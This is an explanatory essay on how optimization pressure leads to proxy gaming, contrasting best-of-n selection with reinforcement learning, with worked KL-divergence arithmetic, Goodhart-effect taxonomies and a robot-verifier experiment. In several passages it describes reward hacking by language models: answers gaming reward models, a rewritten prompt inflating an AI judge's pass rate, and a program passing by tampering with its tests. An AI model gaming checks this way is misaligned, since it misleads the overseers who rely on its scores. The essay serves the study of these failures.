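# Selection and Adaptation as Two Routes from Optimization Pressure to Proxy Gaming

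## What separates selection from adaptation

A proxy is a measure that stands in for a target, which is something a person wants more of but cannot easily measure. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and publication counts are a proxy for good science. Developers of language models often score answers with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and its score is a proxy for answer quality. Proxies like these tend to work until someone optimizes for them. Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control.

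In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that predicts which students will succeed at university, partly from the number of books in the family home. Success at university is the target and the book count is the proxy. A family that learns that the model counts books can buy more of them, which may win the child a place without making the child any better prepared. This is proxy gaming, meaning a rise in the proxy without a matching rise in the target, whether or not anyone intends it.

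Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes the proxy up. A university that uses this measure to admit one applicant in fifty applies more pressure than one that uses it to admit four in five, and the pressure on families grows as a place becomes more valuable. A gaming curve plots the target, or the gap between proxy and target, against the pressure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a clear example from the training of legal reasoning models. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from -0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero.

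Some gap between proxy and target is nearly unavoidable. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* attributes this to limits of time and information: journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but nobody has that information yet. But not every gap is exploitable. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top scorer does no harm. Choosing the top scorer can do harm when the error favors some candidates over others.

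Optimization pressure can then act on that error in two ways. In selection, someone raises the proxy by choosing among candidates without changing how they behave, as when an admissions office favors applicants from homes with the most books but doesn't tell families. In adaptation, the proxy rises because a person or a model behaves differently in response to it, as when families buy books to improve their children's chances of admission.

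### Alice, Bob and the French speaker

The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott uses a deliberately silly story to isolate the difference between selection and adaptation. Alice and Bob each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Both decide to test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French.

Alice stands on a street corner and asks passers-by to translate the phrase, without telling them why. The first person who manages it very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster that gives the phrase, the prize and his location. The first person to see the poster uses a chatbot to translate the phrase and collects the money.

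Suppose that 100 people pass each corner, that five of them speak French, and that one other happens to know the phrase. Six people can pass Alice's test, and five of them speak French, so her winner is a French speaker with probability 5/6. By the time the same 100 people reach Bob, all of them can pass. His winner speaks French with probability 5/100, the same as if he had given the money to one of them at random.

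The two tests use the same words but differ in why people pass. People who can translate a French phrase without warning usually can because they know French. The poster gives everybody another way to pass, and once everybody passes, the results no longer distinguish those who know French from those who don't. MacDermott uses the story to support a calculation that screening finished AI models with a fallible misalignment test keeps the test informative, while training models on it may not.

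Alice's test keeps its meaning but gets no better, so one winner in six is still a fluke. It keeps its meaning only while people don't know about it. If she stays all afternoon and word gets round, the crowd at her corner starts to look like Bob's. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how economists dealt with this problem. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative published forecast would change the economy it was meant to predict. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered that such a forecast can still come true. They distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can change the events they predict.

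Adaptation doesn't have to be gaming either. If Bob had put up his poster two years in advance, some people might have taken French lessons, but using a chatbot was much easier. Researchers in strategic classification, the study of how people respond to a known decision rule, used to assume that any response was manipulation. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops that assumption, because the same actions that change a classifier's inputs can also improve the outcome it is meant to predict. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) lets people choose between manipulation and improvement, and its examples of manipulation are cosmetic edits to a resume and cheating on a test.

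### A practical test

In a real case, the proxy is working by selection if the candidates would have behaved the same had nobody ever applied it. If they would have behaved differently, at least some adaptation is going on.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey in effect formalizes this question. Its central device is the distribution map, a function that takes a predictive model and returns the population of people and outcomes that would exist after someone deployed that model. The map's sensitivity, ε, limits how far the population can shift for a given change in the model. When ε is zero, the population is the same whatever model anyone deploys, as in Alice's corner. When ε is above zero, the candidates may respond, a little or a lot, so the practical test is a matter of degree.

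Best-of-n sampling is about as pure a case of selection as exists. The base policy is the language model before any pressure from the proxy, and can be thought of as a probability distribution over answers. Best-of-n draws n answers from it, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Users therefore see high-scoring answers more often, but the reward model has no effect on which n answers the base policy generates.

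Reinforcement learning (RL) fails the test. It repeatedly samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. After a thousand rounds, the model gives answers that the base policy would almost never have given. As Wahi notes, a standard language model assigns some probability to every possible sequence of words, so training rarely creates an answer from nothing. Instead, it raises the probability of an answer that would not have appeared in a million draws until the model gives it routinely.

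Adaptation doesn't require a change to the weights, either. In a production system Wahi describes, an automated process rewrote a model's instructions to score better with an AI judge. One rewrite adopted vocabulary the judge favored, which raised the pass rate for the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change how precisely the system identified defects.

Hiring by test score can be a case of selection or adaptation, depending on what applicants know. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, came close to running the practical test as an experiment. Participants described how they approach tasks. On a seven-point scale of analytical style, those who were told nothing about an assessment averaged 5.42, those who believed a human would assess them averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85, apparently because they thought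 an AI values analysis. With a hiring cutoff of 6, 27% of participants would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. This is good evidence of adaptation, but it is less clear that it is gaming, because participants were describing themselves in a made-up application and nobody measured how well they could do a job.

Bonus pay usually involves both routes. When a firm starts paying for each sale, its existing staff may begin pushing customers to sign things they don't need. This is a conduct effect, because the same people behave differently. People who always sold that way may also join, and less pushy colleagues may leave. This is a sorting effect, which changes the firm's average behavior even if no individual changes. Sales figures alone cannot separate the two effects. In principle, one can separate them by asking whether each salesperson would have sold the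 same way without the bonus.

The test is hard to apply to one kind of case. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 honest laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives. Careful labs publish less. At each step an old lab dies and a productive one founds a new lab, which inherits its parent's methods with small random changes. Over time, effort falls sharply and false discoveries become more common, though no lab responds to the incentive to publish more. The paper compares this to giraffes, whose necks grew longer over generations without any giraffe stretching its neck.

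For each individual lab, this is selection. Over many generations, though, the population fails the practical test, because the surviving labs would not have been like that if new labs had never been founded on the basis of publication counts. Selection therefore amounts to adaptation when traits are inherited, but not when there is a single round of choosing and nothing is copied afterward.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

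*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits Goodhart's law into four effects, according to what breaks the link between proxy and target. The basketball examples in the table come from *New paper* (2018), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization.

| Effect | What happens | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
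| Regressional | Choosing a high proxy value also chooses noise | A random seven-footer in their twenties probably plays worse than the best player, who is 6'3" | Selection only |
| Extremal | At extreme proxy values the usual relationship no longer holds | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk | Selection only |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy by a means that leaves the target alone | A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball, because tall people are good at it | An intervention |
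| Adversarial | Others with goals of their own exploit the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height | A responding agent |

Alice is open to the regressional effect because of the passer-by who happened to know the phrase, while Bob is a victim of the adversarial effect. Manheim and Garrabrant also class incentives such as bonuses as adversarial, and call the result a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

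Selection by itself can produce only the regressional and extremal effects. Adaptation can produce all four, because a responding person or a trained model can also end up among noisy or extreme cases, and may get there faster. The causal effect doesn't require an opponent. If training makes a model's answers longer because the reward model scores longer answers higher, the proxy rises while quality stays the same, whether or not the model has aims of its own.

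### Why control is a different idea

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) draws a similar-sounding distinction, based on how an optimization process explores its options. A selection process in this sense can try an option, score it and try another, and only the final choice counts. The standard example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that proposes solution after solution and keeps improving on them. A control process follows a single path and can't go back, so each decision matters. For example, a heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and steers, but gets only one attempt. Demski also classes a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds as a control process, since the payoff from every pull counts.

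David Manheim then tried to work out which Goodhart effects threaten selection and which threaten control. Regressional and extremal effects looked most dangerous for selection. Causal failures looked worse for control, because a controller that breaks something cannot reset the world and start over. Causal failures may also need very little optimization pressure. Manheim's *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* gives the example of filling a cup with water. Filling it until it overflows is an extremal failure and takes persistence, but someone moving the cup to catch more water can smash it against a wall with one careless push.

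Demski was not convinced, because saying that a process has gone wrong by pursuing a proxy requires both a proxy and a target to compare. A search algorithm's explicit objective can serve as the proxy, but a missile only behaves as if it had an objective, and an observer has to guess what it is. Demski was at first inclined to apply the Goodhart effects only to selection, with the causal effect as a possible exception, and to treat RL separately because it responds to a definite feedback signal. Later in the exchange he allowed that the effects might apply to controllers in a more complicated way. Both men called their views on this fuzzy and weakly held.

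Control is not the same as adaptation. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction improves the score. Demski places it "solidly" on the selection side, because it doesn't matter how badly the network performs partway through training, and Manheim agrees that it is mostly selection. Yet it counts as adaptation by the practical test, because the score changes how the network behaves. A thermostat, by contrast, controls a room's temperature without adapting, since its own rule never changes.

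People outside this exchange also dispute the label. *Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between behavior shaped by selection and behavior guided by predictions, also classifies gradient descent as selection. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it chooses among all the small steps available from the current weights. That is a fair description, but each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. As with the laboratories, later candidates exist only because of earlier scoring, and that is enough to make the process adaptation in the sense that matters for gaming.

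### Measuring pressure with KL divergence

Comparing selection and adaptation requires a common scale for optimization pressure. Counting candidates or training steps doesn't provide one, because a thousand candidates and a thousand training steps are not equivalent amounts of pressure. Manheim adds that a long search may only mean that the problem was hard or the algorithm poor. For language models, researchers often use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence to measure how far the answers have moved from the base policy.

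The recipe is short. For each possible answer, divide its new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm. Then average these logarithms, weighting each answer by its new probability:

KL(new, old) = sum over answers of new × ln(new / old)

The unit is the nat. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the divergence.

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, one short and one long, and initially gives each half the time. Training against a reward model that scores long answers higher moves it to 90% long. The divergence from the initial model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Papers often use the square root of the divergence, written d, which here is about 0.61. The divergence is much larger when training makes a rare answer common. If the long answer had started at 1%, reaching 90% would have meant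 a divergence of 3.8 nats.

Selection changes the same quantity. If we draw two answers from the original 50–50 model and keep the one the reward model prefers, the result is long unless both draws are short, so it is long 75% of the time. This is a KL divergence of 0.13 nats from the original model, within the general upper bound for best-of-n, which grows only logarithmically with n.

Wahi shows that the distance a policy moves limits how much it can widen the average gap between proxy and target. If the proxy's error on any answer lies within a range of width M, moving a distance d can widen that gap by at most about 0.71 × M × d. Within that limit, direction matters more than distance. In Wahi's example, three worthless answers start out equally likely, and the proxy wrongly gives one of them a full point, so the average proxy score starts at 0.33. A policy that shifts toward one of the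 other two answers moves 0.28 nats, and its average score falls to 0.15. A policy that games the proxy by shifting slightly toward the overrated answer moves only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as far, and its average score rises to 0.40.

In the two-answer example, only one mix of answers favors the long answer and lies 0.13 nats from the base policy, so a filter and a trained model that both fit that description are indistinguishable. A real language model has vastly more possible answers, so best-of-n and RL can move equally far from the same base policy but produce quite different distributions of answers, with different amounts of gaming.

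## Predicting the curve when the best of many is chosen

Best-of-n is simple enough that much of its gaming curve follows from arithmetic. For a given question, an answer's percentile is the chance that a fresh draw from the base policy would get no higher a proxy score. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. Best-of-n makes n draws and returns the highest-scoring one, so the returned answer falls below percentile u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. With 100 draws, the returned answer has a 63% chance of being in the top 1%.

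### Turning candidates into nats

Near percentile u, best-of-n multiplies the base policy's probability by n × u^(n−1), which is the slope of u^n. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the answers that best-of-n returns:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For the highest of n draws, the average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | d | Average percentile of the returned answer |
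|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 90.9 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 99.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 99.998 |

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie, which also rules out drawing the same answer twice. Many researchers used the formula as if it were exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model outputs heads or tails with equal probability and the proxy prefers heads. Best-of-n can at most output heads every time, which is 0.69 nats from the base policy, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when repeats are rare. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The formula therefore suits long free-form answers but can badly overstate the distance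 for multiple-choice ones.

Because the distance grows with the logarithm of n, each further gain requires multiplying the number of samples. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds about 2.2 nats and takes 90 more draws, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 2.3 nats and takes 9,000 more. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* concludes that best-of-n is only suitable for a small amount of optimization.

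Wahi's limit on the gap between proxy and target has a counterpart for the target itself. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that if the target lies on a fixed scale, its average can rise by at most about 0.71 × the width of the scale × d. For best-of-n, this limit is informative only when n is small, because by n = 20 it exceeds the width of the scale.

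### Ordinary noise discounts the gain

How much the target rises with the proxy depends on the proxy's errors. In the simplest case, the proxy is the sum of the target and independent noise, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the returned answer has an average proxy score of √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55.

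The target and the noise have the same distribution, so someone who knows only their sum should expect each to have contributed half of that gain. The expected target gain is therefore about 1.77, and the reward model's score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

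Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables. The target's share of the proxy gain is its share of the variance:

target gain = proxy gain × target variance / (target variance + noise variance)

With a noise variance of 4, the target gains one-fifth as much as the proxy, so best-of-100 raises the proxy by 5.61 and the target by 1.12. This reward model is much worse, but the target still rises with every increase in n because noise of this kind only shrinks the gain.

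Yet in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the target under best-of-n rose and then fell. They infer that something other than this kind of noise contributed, and attribute most of the fall to the extremal effect, in which high-scoring answers were increasingly unlike the ones the reward model had learned from.

### What makes the curve turn down

A small change to the example bends the curve. Suppose the proxy equals the target for 999 answers in 1,000, and the remaining answer gets 20 extra points for an irrelevant feature, such as a phrase that the reward model scores too highly, which is equally common in good and bad answers. On a random sample of answers, this proxy looks far better than the noisy one.

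| n | Target gain with ordinary noise | Target gain with a rare bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 3,000 | 2.51 | 0.89 |
| 60,000 | 3.02 | 2.32 |

At n = 100, there is a 90% chance that no candidate has the bonus, in which case best-of-n picks the best answer. At n = 3,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one candidate has it, and the winner is then the best of about three answers instead of the best of 3,000. The target recovers as n grows further, because at n = 60,000 about 60 candidates have the same bonus and the best of them is quite good.

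A plot of the average target at each proxy percentile is enough to predict the curve for any proxy. The expected target under best-of-n is a weighted average over this plot, with a weight of n × u^(n−1) at percentile u, so a larger n puts more weight on the highest percentiles. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to show that if the target declines at the very top of the proxy ranking, the curve must eventually decline too. They tested this on 60,000 answers that a small language model gave to a single prompt. They made the proxy identical to the true reward except among the top scorers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. The true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. If the misranked answers are the top 5%, the winner has about a 50% chance of being one of them at n = 14 and a 92% chance at n =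 50.

Khalaf and colleagues also claim that the curve can have at most one turning point, but this is too strong because the rare-bonus curve has two, a peak near n = 150 and a trough near n = 3,000. Capping the target at some large finite value would meet the conditions of their theorem without removing either one. A developer therefore can't assume that a target still rising at n = 100 will keep rising, or that a falling one will keep falling.

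One large batch of answers is enough to estimate the curve for many values of n. OpenAI's method is to score each answer with both the proxy and a trusted measure of the target, then sort the answers by proxy score. With a batch of 1,000, the expected target score for best-of-50 is a weighted average of the target scores in the batch, where each answer's weight is the chance that it would have the highest proxy score in a random 50 of the 1,000. The same batch gives estimates for every n up to 1,000, though those at the high end depend on a handful of answers with the highest proxy scores.

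Learned reward models do produce this rise and fall. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a general-purpose reward model to choose the answer. For several base policies, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. They also prove that best-of-n can degrade once n passes a threshold, even when the reward model's average squared error is small. The average over the base policy's answers can be small even if the errors on rare answers are large. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model with a mean squared error of 0.0001 could be slightly wrong on every answer, or perfect except for one answer in 10,000 that it misjudges by a full point. Best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing that answer.

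Huang and colleagues find that best-of-n, even with the best choice of n, can fall short of what a more cautious algorithm achieves. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that this depends on measuring success by average reward. If success means how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to one from the base policy, and the reward model's error means how often it gets such comparisons wrong, then a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal. The two sides disagree about how good the peak of the curve is, but both accept that too large an n leads to gaming and that the curve can then fall.

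### Heavy-tailed errors

The target eventually recovered because the rare bonus had a fixed size. If there are always rarer answers with still larger errors, we will keep picking them as n grows, and the target may never recover.

This depends on the tail of the error, or how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution has a light tail: of all values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are also above five. Thomas and Kwa explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* why this matters. When both target and error have normal tails, a very high total most likely comes from a fair amount of each, because an extreme amount of either is rare. When the tails are heavy, it most likely comes from an enormous amount of one and an ordinary amount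 of the other. If the error has the heavier tail, the enormous one is nearly always the error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalized this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* as theorems in which the proxy is the target plus an error.

| Kind of pressure | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep answers above a proxy threshold, and raise the threshold | Error independent of target; target has a finite mean; error subexponential, with a tail heavier than the target's by more than a factor of its size | Average target returns to the base policy's average |
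| The same | Error independent of target, with a tail thinner than any exponential; target has a finite mean and no upper limit | Average target grows without limit |
| Hold the policy within a KL limit, however small | Proxy scores heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the base policy; independence not needed | Some policy within the limit has an average proxy score as high as one likes |
| Penalize KL divergence, and relax the penalty | Error and target independent and light-tailed; target has no upper limit; proxy scores continuous | Average target grows without limit |

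Being subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two errors is very large, the cause is almost always one very large error.

The threshold results also apply to best-of-n. The winner is an ordinary draw from the base policy that beats the runner-up, so the runner-up's score acts as the threshold, and it rises with n. Under heavy-tailed independent error, the target gain therefore rises at first as n grows, then falls back to zero. It never goes below zero, because a better answer always has a better chance of clearing the threshold. One reader of the original post objected that "catastrophic" is an odd name for ending up where one started. The reply was that it is a bad outcome if alignment training leaves a developer's model no more aligned than before.

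El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and target is decisive. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the target, from a strong form, in which it harms the target.

The weak point of the threshold theorems is their assumption that errors are independent of true quality. Another reader gave the example of an expert judging AI safety proposals. The expert's errors on ordinary proposals may look like random noise, but a proposal full of superhumanly clever manipulation would fool the expert precisely because it is bad. Thomas and Kwa accept that such extremal failures are probably more important overall, but they studied independent errors because it is more surprising that these alone can wipe out the gains.

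Even a harmless-looking dependence between the proxy's error and the target can stop selection from improving the target. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the target is normal with variance 1. The proxy scores answers more than one standard deviation from the average perfectly, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost every answer with a very high score is a mediocre one with a large positive error, because only mediocre answers receive noise, and that noise varies more than quality does. As the score rises, the average target value approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest error to reach a given score. With either limit, the gain stops growing. If the proxy had added the same noise to every answer, the gain would have grown without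 limit, so making the proxy more accurate on excellent answers made selection worse.

Real reward models have so far shown little sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source ones, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences generated by a language model, and found scores that mostly looked normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring text also found no extreme scores. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Since light-tailed independent errors would not make the curve fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline seen by Gao and colleagues came from errors that depend on quality. They could not rule out heavy tails in text they didn't search.

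The result about KL limits is the strangest in the table, but a numerical example makes it plausible. Suppose the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t³. The base policy then gives an answer scoring above 10,000 once in a trillion draws. A policy that gives such answers once in 1,000 draws, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, gains at least 10 points of average score from them, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.02 nats. Giving answers that score above a million once in 100,000 draws also adds at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the target is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such small divergences. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't show that a gain in the proxy reflects a gain in the target.

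This statement is about which policies exist. Best-of-n can't produce these policies, because it would have to make some answers a billion times as likely as they were before selection.

### No answer becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n can return an answer only if the base policy draws it. An answer with probability p fails to appear in one draw with probability 1 − p, and in all n draws with probability (1 − p)^n. Best-of-n therefore returns it with probability at most

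1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model gives a particular gaming answer with probability p, the chance that best-of-n selects it is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples. That is never more than n × p, the sum of the chances for each sample. The same limits apply to a class of gaming answers whose probabilities add up to p. If every answer in the class outscores every answer outside it, best-of-n selects one from the class with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^n.

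| Probability of gaming under the base policy | Limit at n = 100 | Limit at n = 1,000 | Limit at n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.006% |

The limit holds no matter how badly the reward model misjudges the answer. An absurd string of text with an infinite proxy score does no harm if the base policy never writes it. The limit also means that the reward model's average error on the answers best-of-n returns is at most n times its average error on the base policy's answers, and a developer can measure the latter error directly.

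The limit applies to each question separately, so a system that answers a million questions with n = 100 could return about 100 gaming answers even if each sample has only a one-in-a-million chance of gaming. The limit also offers little protection against gaming that is already common. If one answer in 20 games the reward model, best-of-100 may return a gaming answer 99.4% of the time. The same limit applies to good answers, so best-of-n cannot find a solution that the base policy has almost no chance of producing.

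### A test on robots

The best recent experiment on these predictions comes from robotics. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They left the model unchanged and had it propose up to 75 short sequences of movement at a time. A physics simulator, acting as the verifier, predicted the result of each sequence. It gave a safety score from −1 to 0 for predicted violations, such as touching an obstacle or a person's hand, and a task score from −1 to 1 for progress toward the goal. The simulated robot carried out the first five steps of the sequence with the highest average of the two scores, then chose again.

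The experiment covered 60 task cases with ten repetitions each, at n = 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75. Because the verifier was a simulator, the researchers could control exactly how it was wrong. One version added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, to the predicted positions of objects. Two others made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The errors affected only the scoring, so the researchers could use an accurate copy of the simulator to measure how good each chosen movement really was.

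| Verifier | n | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position errors | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Across all 60 cases, selection with a flawed verifier still helped a little, but gaming reduced the benefit. The reduction was largest with position errors, where the verifier gave the chosen movements an average score of 0.190, but their accurate score was 0.020, and robots completed tasks safely about as often as with no selection.

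Some groups of tasks did show a decline. When the arm was too strong, safe completion on the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Extra runs showed a similar drop in safe completion, from 77% to 64%. With position errors, the success rate for handing over a can of soda fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. But Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and each soda figure comes from ten episodes. In the human-safety group, the verifier's score also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so that decline isn't a clear case of the proxy rising while the target falls.

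The evidence about individual choices is more convincing. Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule to saved decisions from the runs with position errors. The rule discarded every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe and took the one with the best task score from the rest. It picked a movement that was actually unsafe 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. Part of the increase may be an artifact, because the count for 5 candidates leaves out 268 decisions at which the rule rejected every candidate. But the same kind of mistake also became more common when the arm was too weak (from 17 to 50) and when it was too strong (from 16 to 42). A larger n gives the verifier more chances to be wrong about a movement that looks both safe and productive, and a filter that relies on the same verifier can't catch those errors.

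A robot also chooses many times in one episode, up to 40 in these tests. If each sampled movement has a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous but looking ideal, best-of-75 selects such a movement in at most 0.75% of decisions, but the chance of selecting at least one over 40 decisions can be as high as 26%.

The researchers also tried softer selection, which picks a candidate at random but favors higher scores. A setting called β controls how strongly: at zero all candidates are equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. They kept n at 75 and tried four values of β. The best results for safe completion were:

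| Verifier error | Best β | Safe completion, ordinary → softer | Violations, ordinary → softer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position errors | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Very soft selection, at β = 0.5, lost most of the benefit of having a verifier. The gains in the table are modest. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so chance alone could produce differences of this size, and picking the best of four settings after the fact is itself a form of best-of-n selection. Two of the softer results beat the 49.8% that ordinary selection achieved with a perfect verifier. If that isn't luck, the accurate simulator's score was also an imperfect proxy, because it covered only the next five steps of a task that could take 200.

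## Predicting the curve when a model is trained on the proxy

Best-of-n samples every answer from the same base policy, so doubling n can at most double the chance of returning a gaming answer. RL has no such limit, because each round of training starts from the model the previous round produced. If one update makes a gaming behavior slightly more likely, the next round samples it slightly more often and can reinforce it more.

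### One update, step by step

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide each update into four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to one prompt, say 16 of them.
2. The proxy scores each answer, for example 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.
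3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

The next update samples from the changed model.

The third step affects how strongly training reinforces gaming. Suppose one of the 16 programs passes by tampering with the tests. If the other 15 fail, its advantage is about 3.9. If seven of the others pass honestly, its advantage is 1. If all 15 others pass, every score is the same and the model learns nothing from the group. Training therefore reinforces tampering most on problems that the model can't solve honestly.

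Developers often penalize a model for moving away from a reference model, typically the one that training started from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty weight times the KL divergence from the reference model. If training runs until this objective stops improving, the odds of a gaming answer are its starting odds times e^(r/w), where r is its reward advantage over other answers and w is the penalty weight. With r = 1 and w = 0.1, a behavior that starts at one in a million levels off at about 2%. Halving the weight to 0.05 raises that to 99.8%.

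### A behavior whose odds grow by a fixed factor

The odds of a behavior are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that each update multiplies the odds of gaming by e^0.1, or about 1.105. The logarithm of the odds then rises by 0.1 a step:

log-odds after t steps = starting log-odds + 0.1 × t

A one-in-a-million behavior starts at log-odds of −13.8, so it takes about 138 steps to reach log-odds of 0, which is a probability of 50%.

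| Step | Probability of gaming |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million |
| 46 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 92 | 1% |
| 116 | 10% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 160 | 90% |
| 184 | 99% |

Every step multiplies the odds of gaming by the same factor, but gaming is barely visible for the first two-thirds of the steps it takes to reach a 50% rate. At step 69, halfway to the step where the rate reaches 50%, a developer who read 100 answers would have about a 9% chance of finding even one case. Later, the rate rises from 10% to 90% in 44 steps.

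Best-of-n would need about 693,000 samples for every answer to return the same behavior half the time. RL would use about 35,000 samples in total during training (138 steps of 256 samples each), and the trained model would then game the proxy half the time on a single draw. If the behavior had started ten times rarer, best-of-n would need ten times as many samples, while RL would need only 23 more steps.

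This calculation leaves out the fact that RL can't directly reinforce a behavior the model never samples. If we draw 35,000 samples from the base policy, they probably won't include a one-in-a-million behavior. At 256 samples a step, the first instance would take about 3,900 steps to appear on average. Rad and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a behavior with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but in a run of a few hundred steps, one in a million has nearly the same effect. The point at which the curve starts to rise therefore depends on luck, how many answers the developer samples, and how much the model explores.

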